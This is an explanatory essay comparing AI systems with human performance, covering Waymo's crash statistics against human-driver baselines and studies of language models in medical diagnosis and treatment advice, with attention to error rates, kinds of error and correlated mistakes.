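Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its published comparison with human drivers in the same places includes every crash of a given severity, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
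|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% below the baseline, with 7 crashes where about 93 were expected. Waymo produced these figures about its own product, but its researchers published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and the underlying crash reports are public because US regulators require every operator of self-driving cars to file them.

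Calculating the human crash rate took more work than calculating Waymo's. The researchers began with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven, and kept only passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads to match the rest of the comparison. They counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company knows only its own cars' miles, so comparing its rate with human crashes per mile would make its cars look about twice as dangerous as they are.

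Next, because crowded districts have more crashes than quiet ones, the researchers weighted each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. Finally, they adjusted for unreported crashes. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so they divided the reported human injury rate by 0.68, which raised it by 47%. Without that step, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. They made no such adjustment for crashes that set off airbags or caused serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

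The mileage figures are yearly averages, so the results can't account for the time of day, even though crash rates are generally higher late at night. The results also come from cities with little snow.

Waymo had so few serious-injury crashes that the estimated reduction needs a margin of error. A 95% reduction with 55 fewer crashes means that Waymo had 3 where the baseline predicts 58. Under a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, an observed count of 3 is compatible at 95% confidence with a true average between 0.6 and 8.8. The true reduction is therefore probably between 85% and 99%, if the baseline is right.

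### An outside count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, has made its own comparison. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of 977 incidents involving self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024. They dropped about a quarter, which had happened off public roads, with a person driving, or without a real crash. Ignoring damage to expensive sensors, they then asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the remaining 736 to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 159. One incident they rejected was a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot.

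Waymo's cars accounted for 64 of the 159 crashes with no driver on board, in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Crashes that injured someone were 81% less frequent. The numbers for rarer kinds of crash are too small to support firm conclusions. Waymo's cars hit cyclists slightly more often than human drivers did, but that estimate is based on three crashes, and its confidence interval runs from 62% fewer to 3.7 times as many.

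IIHS and Waymo both find reductions in crashes, but they disagree on which city had the larger one. Waymo's comparison shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 76% fewer in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in using police-reportability as a measure. The two human baselines also differ. The table gives injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, after removing the allowance for unreported crashes from Waymo's figures.

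| City | Waymo's human baseline | IIHS's human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.28 |

The baselines for Phoenix and Los Angeles agree remarkably well, given that the two teams worked separately. In San Francisco, Waymo's human baseline has 3.6 times as many injury crashes as the IIHS baseline. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave most weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's choice is probably fairer, since its cars don't drive much in the quieter suburbs. But if you put the IIHS baseline into Waymo's comparison and restore the allowance for unreported crashes, the 90% reduction in San Francisco becomes 64%. Waymo has fewer injury crashes under either baseline, but the size of the reduction depends a good deal on which streets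 the baseline covers.

Waymo's cars also have different kinds of crashes than human drivers do. According to Teoh and colleagues, they rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than people did, though that figure rests on only two crashes. Other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often. In Waymo's data, nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and there were only 15 crashes between vehicles at intersections, where the baseline predicts 404. In *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and thought Waymo could not have prevented most of them.

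Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, so the analysis could include companies that don't publish their mileage. Single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, made up a smaller share of self-driving crashes than of human crashes. The share was between a fifth and a bit over half as large, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. Crashes while turning across the path of an oncoming vehicle also made up a smaller share, but this finding is weaker because a language model sorted the crash reports into types and Jang had no good way to check how it classified turns.

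About half of Waymo's cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, which makes it less likely that a crash injures someone. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones, but the figure was 44% when the driverless car had passengers. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap in how often a crash injures someone. They explain much less of the gap in how often crashes happen. Waymo points out that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and its airbag crashes have fallen by as much as its injury crashes.

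### What the critics dispute

Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for decades, thinks Waymo's claims are overstated and would not apply to other companies even if they were true. He expects it will take years to learn the net effect on safety at scale. Until then, he thinks society will compare robotaxis with people one incident at a time, even if a utilitarian might prefer a different approach.

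Others object to the kinds of mistakes the cars make. In an article for Bloomberg, David Zipper cited cars driving into floodwater and through a crime scene where police had drawn their guns. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that the question is how often each kind of mistake happens. That reply is strong when deciding whether to allow robotaxis, because a person injured by a drunk driver is no better off because the error was familiar. It is weaker when somebody has to prevent the next mistake, because familiar errors are easier to anticipate. Police officers, for example, know roughly what a human driver will do at a roadblock.

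A group called Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's taxis and hired cars and concluded that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a much higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter on transport, says the claim is wrong. It is hard to reconcile with Waymo's figures, which show three serious crashes in 271 million miles, or one in 90 million. To do much better, New York's drivers would need a rate less than a twentieth of the human baseline in Waymo's cities. More likely, the two sides counted different things. Taxi drivers would be a good yardstick for robotaxis, but Waymo says no public source gives their crashes and mileage across a wide range of severities.

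### School buses and a child in Santa Monica

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In the US, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Schools in Austin documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo finished updating the software in more than 3,000 cars in November 2025 and recalled them in December.

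A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 cars. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, is looking into the same behaviour, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

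Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, so a fair comparison would require knowing what share of them each group passes. The cases do show that Waymo's cars can share an error. If one driver in Austin ignores a bus's lights, the next driver may well stop, but a fault in one Waymo is likely to be in every car with the same software. As with KataGo's weakness to rings of stones, one round of repairs may not have been enough.

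Waymo also recalled cars in June 2026 over a fault that let them enter closed work zones, and in November California barred its cars from the state's freeways after they drove into closed sections, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report. The crash comparisons exclude freeways, so they could not have revealed this problem beforehand.

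At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl crossing a street near her school in Santa Monica. NHTSA (2026) noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The girl ran out from behind one of the vehicles. Waymo says the car detected her at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. She had minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes the company's claim, based on its peer-reviewed model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of one at 6 mph.

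The Robot Report observed that the claim is hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video. Even if the claim is correct, it is only about braking. The model seems to put a human driver in the same place at the same speed and compare reactions, but a person might have chosen a different speed. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argued that the car had probably been over the 15 mph school limit moments earlier, though NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) places the collision itself where the limit was 25 mph.

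With the same braking, the car would have stopped before it reached her if it had been going 15 mph instead of 17. When a car brakes steadily over a fixed distance, the square of its speed falls by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph lowers the square by 289 − 36 = 253, which is more than the square of 15 (225). The human driver in Waymo's model slows only from 17 to 14 mph, which lowers the square by 289 − 196 = 93, so that driver would have had to be going slightly under 10 mph to stop in time. Some parents, but not all, drive that slowly past double-parked cars at drop-off time.

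### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

None of these comparisons shows whether robotaxis kill fewer people. Suppose the true rate of deaths is $r$ per mile. The probability of driving $n$ miles without any is

$$P(0) = e^{-rn}.$$

To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a typical American figure from the 2010s, you need enough deathless miles that a car with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of doing as well:

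$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

This figure comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier cites the paper for its conclusion that safety must be measured in other ways besides comparisons on the road.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of that number, which applies only if nobody has died. One death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Waymo reports deaths only together with serious injuries, and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths alone.

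The number of miles required also depends on which human crash rate is the yardstick. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. That is about twice RAND's rate, mainly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each driver. With this yardstick, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would meet the requirement. The 50 million Waymo miles that IIHS studied, which ran up to 2024, included no fatal crashes. This was weak evidence about deaths, because average human drivers would have averaged only 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance and would have had none about a third of the time.

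Measuring a death rate is much harder than showing that it is below some limit. Measuring a rate near 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Waymo added about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace it would need 44 years, and it will have replaced its software many times by then. Its published figures already combine miles from many versions, reasonably, because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyse. But this means nobody can be sure that the newest version is as safe as the average of the old ones.

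One way round this is to look at serious injuries. If they have fallen by about 95%, deaths have probably fallen too, because the same high-speed crashes tend to cause both. That inference would be safe for human drivers, but a machine could in principle cause few serious injuries and still make rare fatal errors, like Ben, the clerk whose cheap mistakes didn't predict his 50,000-dollar one.

### The average driver and the careful one

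A Streetsblog USA headline calls the bar set by human drivers "way too low", and IIHS researchers Teoh and colleagues partly agree. They write that beating human crash rates doesn't make a car "safe", because those rates include impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. They consider it legitimate to compare a car with either how people actually drive or how well a person could drive. Waymo defends using all drivers as the benchmark, arguing that this measures the change from the status quo.

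Excluding drunk drivers from the human baseline means removing their miles as well as their crashes. The crashes are easy to remove, but nobody records how many miles people drive drunk. As an invented example, suppose that bad driving of all kinds takes up 10% of miles and causes half of all crashes. The other 90% of miles then have a crash rate 0.56 times the average. Waymo's rate in the IIHS study was 0.32 times the average, which is still 42% lower. For everyone else to match Waymo, bad driving would have to cause 71% of crashes in its 10% of miles, which seems unlikely but not absurd.

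Comparing Waymo with new cars avoids the problem of the missing mileage. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. It had 86% and 90% fewer than people driving the latest generation of cars, which often brake or warn the driver automatically. Newer cars therefore explain very little of the difference.

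Waymo also compares its software with a hypothetical driver who is never impaired and always watching the traffic conflict. The 14 mph figure in Santa Monica appears to come from a model of this kind. In an earlier study, the company reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations depend on Waymo's own model of how crashes unfold, but they provide evidence about fatal crashes without waiting for deaths to occur.

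Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* explains that Koopman prefers a "careful and competent" driver as the yardstick. An attentive driver brakes quickly when a child runs out, but a careful and competent one also adjusts to the setting and has already slowed down because there is a school, it is 8:30 and somebody has double-parked.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Much of the Act depends on detailed rules that the government has to make first, and in 2025 ministers planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. A UN regulation on systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, in force since 2021, also refers to a competent and careful human driver. UN regulators scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a wider regulation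 for automated driving with a similar standard. US federal law has no equivalent, though NHTSA can demand a recall when it finds a defect, as it may over the school buses.

Britain already judges people this way, since careless driving there means falling below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. The standard is therefore a norm and has no error rate. Nobody can look up how often careful and competent drivers crash, because everyone who causes a crash by driving badly has, on that occasion, failed to be one. A regulator could still use it to judge a single incident, such as Santa Monica, or to set test scenarios. For whole fleets it will probably need crash statistics as well, and those bring back the average driver. (Surveys of how safe people want such cars to be would give a different bar again, and aircraft regulators use a fixed failure target with no human driver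 or pilot in it.)

### The argument for not waiting

The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents American state safety officials, responded to the IIHS study by arguing, in effect, that people fail too. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, GHSA's chief executive complains that the public has expected self-driving cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

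In a study that Waymo cites, RAND researchers compared introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that the early start would prevent more harm. Suppose a region has 1,000 road deaths a year, and all its cars could become self-driving either now, with 10% fewer deaths, or in ten years, with 90% fewer. If the better cars arrive in ten years either way, starting now saves 1,000 people over the decade. If experience on the road helps developers improve the cars sooner, starting now saves even more.

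Introducing the early cars could also lead to more deaths overall. Once the better cars exist, each year without them means 900 more deaths. If the early cars caused a scandal that delayed the better ones by little more than a year, the delay would cancel out the 1,000 lives saved. There is some precedent for this. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes were enough to close whole programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from General Motors' company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

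Schneier also raises a moral objection. A drug company whose trial harms someone can't escape the rules by pointing out that people would have died of cancer anyway. He finds both this argument and the statistical one compelling. If anything, the drug comparison favors the car companies, because patients in a trial have agreed to take part and the girl in Santa Monica had not. But the people drunk drivers kill didn't agree to anything either, and a regulator who delays a safer car also makes a choice for them.

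It is hard to confirm that a car is 10% safer than human drivers before introducing it. Measuring a death rate to within 10% would take about 35 billion miles of driving, four times as many as measuring it to within 20%. No company could drive that far before launch, so a regulator who followed RAND's argument would be acting on an estimate that only the launch could confirm. This hardly matters any more for Waymo, at least for injuries on city streets, where the measured difference is far larger than 10%, but it matters for the next company. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that US companies have to report their crashes but not their miles, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that a person might have reported to the police, but without the mileage they could not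 tell whether human drivers would have done better or worse.

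## Medicine: error rates, kinds of error and second opinions

Researchers have to search for diagnostic errors, and the rate they find depends on where they look and what they count. Police reports give them a rough count of car crashes, but nobody files a report when a doctor misses a diagnosis, and often neither the doctor nor the patient ever finds out.

### Counting missed diagnoses

According to *Diagnostic Errors in Japanese Community Hospitals and Related Factors*, the US National Academy of Medicine defines a diagnostic error as any failure to explain a patient's health problem accurately and in time, or to tell the patient about it. A correct diagnosis that comes three months late can therefore be an error. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a review of patient records from 21 English general practices, counts only missed opportunities to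 make a correct or timely diagnosis from the evidence available, which excludes illnesses that no doctor could have recognised yet.

The best-known estimate of diagnostic error among American outpatients, based on reviews of medical records, is 5.08%, or about 12 million adults a year. *Factors and impact of physicians' diagnostic errors in malpractice claims in Japan* cites this estimate and lists seven sources of data on diagnostic errors, including autopsies, patient surveys and malpractice claims. Each source misses different errors. A malpractice claim requires a patient who knows about the mistake and is willing to sue, while a record review can find only mistakes that left a trace in the notes.

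Rates are generally higher in hospital. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reviewed the care of 347 patients and found a diagnostic error in 52 of them, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 19.1%). The errors harmed 43 of those patients and did major harm to five, or 1.4% of everyone in the study. Autopsies reveal errors that could have affected the treatment in 10% to 20% of cases. That figure is probably too high for patients in general, because hospitals autopsy only a minority of the people who die, often those whose deaths are puzzling.

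Diagnostic error rates also vary by specialty and disease. *Identification of factors associated with diagnostic error in primary care* gives error rates of 2% to 5% for radiology and pathology, where doctors diagnose from images, and up to 15% for other clinical fields. According to *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning*, doctors miss 2.2% of heart attacks and 62.1% of spinal abscesses, which are rare and can look like ordinary back pain.

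Some of the largest error estimates come from changing the denominator from people to visits. The same work multiplies an error rate of 5% to 20% by 1.3 billion American healthcare visits a year to get 65 to 260 million errors. But the 12 million in the earlier estimate are people, about 5% of American adults, and most people see a doctor more than once a year. Twelve million errors over 1.3 billion visits would be fewer than one error per 100 visits.

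Estimates of deaths from diagnostic error vary just as much. An often-cited range for the United States is 40,000 to 80,000 a year. The National Academy attributes about 10% of patient deaths to diagnostic error, which would be roughly 300,000 a year if it applied to all American deaths. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because an autopsy can show that a missed disease contributed to a death without showing that the patient would otherwise have lived. Researchers have estimated 35.6 cases of avoidable significant harm per 100,000 patients a year in British general practice. Diagnostic error accounts for about 60% of these, or 21 per 100,000.

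These rates can serve as the human baseline for an AI system only if the system faces the same mix of patients. Researchers therefore have to test clinicians and the system on the same cases.

### Hard cases on paper

The most widely reported comparison is Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the answers and test results, making up plausible results for tests the real patient never had. Another model marks the diagnosis, accepting it if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct one.

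Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who objects to expensive tests. With OpenAI's o3 model, it diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly, and tests and visits cost an average of $2,396. A more expensive version reached 85.5%. Twenty-one general physicians from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, diagnosed 19.9% correctly and spent an average of $2,963. The best of them scored 41%.

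The physicians could not use search engines or online medical sources, because the cases and their solutions are on the internet. This restriction was reasonable, but it made the doctors perform worse than they would at work. In October 2026 *Science* published a peer-reviewed version in which doctors could consult references. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system scored 83.2% and the doctors 36.1%. Doctors without references scored 22%, according to PSM's *ШІ Microsoft перевершив лікарів у тестах на діагностику*, a Ukrainian news report. References therefore closed about 14 points of a 61-point gap. On 325 emergency department cases, which were more typical of ordinary hospital work, the system scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%.

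The doctors still worked alone, whereas a general practitioner who suspects a rare cancer normally refers the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is one doctor or a whole hospital team.

A more serious problem is that none of the journal's patients were healthy, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about tiredness and ten of them have a serious disease. A system finds eight of the ten and a doctor finds four, but the system also suspects the disease in 10% of the other 990 patients, and the doctor in 2%. The system then sends 99 people for unnecessary tests and the doctor sends about 20. The four extra diagnoses may well justify the additional testing, depending on the disease and the tests, but cases in which everyone is ill can't show whether they do.

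Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, tested an OpenAI reasoning model on the records of real emergency patients in Boston, at three points between each patient's arrival and admission to the hospital. The model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians, identifies the model as o1 and recommends such systems as a source of second opinions until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive. Hospital staff had already examined the patients in this study and decided what to write in the records.

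### A trial in Kenyan clinics

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system during real care at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The staff were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see most patients without a physician. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to work with a language model that commented on their notes and 51 to work without it. They assigned officers instead of patients because an officer could not easily work with the system for one patient and without it for the next.

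The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, perhaps partly because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The busiest clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other.

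Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI's effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one remains possible. There was little room for improvement, since 98% of patients did well without AI. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. The trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such rare events.

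The officers' notes did improve. Experts who read 2,000 of them found 74% higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis in the AI group and 71% higher odds of an appropriate treatment plan. A comparison on paper alone would have missed how little difference this made to patients over the next two weeks. Some benefits could take longer to appear, such as those from treating high blood pressure, but the officers with AI were no more likely to diagnose or treat it.

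### Counting harmful advice

Diagnostic accuracy leaves out much of what a doctor does. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated with models from 2026) assessed advice on what to do next. The study used 100 cases adapted from messages in which Stanford doctors asked a specialist about a patient. Three physicians independently rated each possible test, drug or other action from 1 to 9, where 1 meant that doing it could severely harm the patient and 9 meant that failing to do it could. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

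Advice from 20 general language models and four clinical tools that search the medical literature before answering could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools did best. Giving no advice could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than even the worst model. But the 37% is a lenient standard, because a patient whose doctor gets no reply from a specialist is still under that doctor's care.

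These figures also rest on the assumption that somebody follows the advice exactly and does nothing else. The marking was strict, and a step that the model only implied often counted as missing.

The comparison with doctors uses a combined score. Precision, $P$, is the share of the recommended actions that are appropriate, and recall, $R$, is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes. The score is

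$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A plan that contains no bad advice but leaves out half of what the patient needs has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and a score of 0.67. Wu and colleagues gave severe items 24 times the weight of mild ones, a much steeper scale than the one on which Ann and Ben barely differed.

They then ran a randomised study with 101 American general physicians. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references but no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI raised their scores, but physicians who used it still scored below many AI systems working alone. This is a fairer comparison than Microsoft's first one because the doctors always had their references. It may still favour the machines, since a busy doctor is less likely to write out routine advice about when to come back, and leaving it out was marked as an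 omission. Most of the cases were non-urgent, and no patient received the plans.

### Omissions, inventions and plausible mistakes

Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in *First, do NOHARM*, although people who worry about AI in medicine often worry about invented facts. *IatroBench* (2026), which tested six models and registered its analysis in advance, also gave every model a higher average score for harmful omissions than for harmful recommendations. The omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, and no model scored above 0.61 for harmful recommendations. A version of Anthropic's Claude Opus marked the responses, and an Opus model had the lowest omission score, so the ranking of the models is less reliable than the overall pattern.

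People often make errors of omission, such as missing a diagnosis. The most direct comparison comes from the Kenyan clinics, where physicians reviewed 1,469 patient records from 2024, before the trial. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports safety concerns in 547 of the clinicians' own notes (37%) and harmful recommendations in 115 of the AI's responses (7.8%). The table shows what was wrong with them, and some had more than one problem.

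| Problem | Clinicians' notes | AI responses |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate medication | 272 (50%) | 54 (47%) |
| Important possible diagnosis left out | 230 (42%) | 37 (32%) |
| Wrong diagnosis | 120 (22%) | 17 (15%) |
| Wrong or unsafe dose | 61 (11%) | 6 (5%) |
| Inappropriate tests | 46 (8%) | 3 (3%) |

The two columns are very similar. The overall rates, 37% and 7.8%, are not fairly comparable, because the clinician had to examine the patient and write the note, while the AI commented on an existing note. The reviewers also counted any safety concern against the clinicians, including 51 they thought had no chance of causing harm, but counted only actively harmful recommendations against the AI.

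The AI, which ran on GPT-4o, produced false or invented content in 50 responses (3.4%). In one, it expanded "FGC" to "female genital circumcision", when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". This is the kind of weird mistake that Schneier and Sanders described, and the clinician who wrote the abbreviation would spot it immediately. In another, it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal. That level is normal at Nairobi's altitude, but a clinician who had recently moved from the coast might believe the AI.

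Errors that look like good medicine are harder to catch. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and sending her to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion, drugs to prevent another reaction, and checks every 15 minutes. A doctor who didn't know that such a severe reaction normally rules out the drug could easily accept this plan, because it includes sensible precautions and follows the patient's wishes. Omissions are harder still to notice because the advice may contain no questionable sentence.

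Models may differ more from doctors in how easily irrelevant details mislead them. Wu and colleagues added details to the cases, such as an old illness, that specialists said should not change the advice, and every model did worse. The physicians didn't see these versions and might also have done worse.

### What clinicians do with the advice

The usual safeguard is a doctor who checks the system's work, but the Kenyan record review gives some reason to doubt that this is enough. Clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of the 115 harmful recommendations fully and 42 partly, so 58% reached the final notes in some form. They seemed to use good advice less. It reduced the risk in only 118 cases, about a fifth of those in which the clinician's own notes had raised a concern. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

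But "adopted" may be too strong. Clinicians made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of all cases. If an officer had already planned an unnecessary antibiotic and the AI recommended it too, the antibiotic would appear in the final notes whether or not the officer read the advice. To measure adoption, researchers would have to plant wrong advice and compare the doctors who saw it with those who didn't.

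In the later trial, a panel examined 1,000 cases in which the system had raised its most serious alert. The panel considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's decision was unjustified in 716 cases. The officer had followed the advice fully in at most 195 of those, so in at least 521 the officer had wrongly disregarded some or all of it.

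The American physicians also left much of GPT-5.4's good advice out of their plans. Those who used the chat averaged only 1.8 messages per case, and sending more made no difference to their scores. If they had added all of the model's recommendations, they would have scored higher than either they or the model did. The doctors evidently knew things the model had left out, even though the model did better overall.

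Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and cancer doctor, and the investor Vinod Khosla wrote a 2026 article on medical AI in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, they argue that human involvement makes AI worse at five basic tasks, from taking a patient's history to managing chronic disease. They predict that by 2030 AI alone will probably outperform doctors who use it. Khosla's son, who also worked on the article, runs a company that treats patients with AI. John Whyte, who heads the association, objects that many of the studies they rely on are simulations. He also cites evidence that most patients can't communicate effectively with language models.

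Wu and colleagues' results partly support Emanuel and Khosla, since the best systems outscored the doctors who used AI. But those systems received a case that a doctor had already written up. Without the doctor, a patient would have to know which symptoms to mention, and there would be no access to the doctor's knowledge that would have made the combined plans better than the model's own.

### Two readers and one tumour

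Correlated errors make a second opinion less useful. Suppose 1,000 scans each show a tumour, and two readers each miss 10% of them. If their misses are independent, the second reader catches 90 of the 100 tumours that the first one missed. Together they miss ten, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same tumours, the second reader catches none of the 100, and together they still miss 10%.

Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If each reader misses a share $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

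$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. (When both readers have the same error rate, $\rho$ equals the error consistency, κ, from the image experiments.)

If a hospital investigates every scan that either of two readers flags, it also investigates more healthy people when the readers' false alarms are independent. If each reader wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans, the hospital investigates 9.75% of healthy people when the false alarms are independent, compared with 5% when both readers flag the same healthy scans.

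Doctors' errors are correlated too. If most doctors miss a spinal abscess because it looks like ordinary back pain, a second doctor who sees the patient that week will probably miss it as well. A second opinion from a model could therefore be more useful than one from another doctor, if the model can recognise what the doctors overlook.

### When models share a wrong answer

Two models may not provide independent opinions, even if they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice questions on many subjects. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

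Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because question writers include wrong answers that tempt people. Two students who both got a question wrong would also choose the same answer more than a third of the time. Some of the answers the models agree on may be correct, with the mistake in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, including one on which they all gave the same answer. I would check the answer key first in a case like that.

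However, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Once the researchers accounted for accuracy and other features, being from the same company raised the models' agreement by only about 2 to 7 percentage points. Getting a second opinion from another company's model therefore helps less than one might expect. Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another, because the grader accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

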